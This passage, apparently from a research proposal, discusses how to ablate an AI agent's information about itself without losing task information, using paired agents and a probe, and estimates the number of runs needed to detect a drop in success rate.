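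The hardest part would be to remove information about the agent without removing information about the task. An agent that can no longer tell a hard bug from an easy one might plan badly, and its success rate would fall for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. The researcher could avoid this by running two agents on the same tasks and fitting the probe to the difference between their success rates, which leaves out the difficulty they share. The experiment would also need about 1,600 independent runs in each group to detect a fall in the success rate from 50% to 45% with the usual 80% probability, though comparing the groups on the same tasks would reduce that number.
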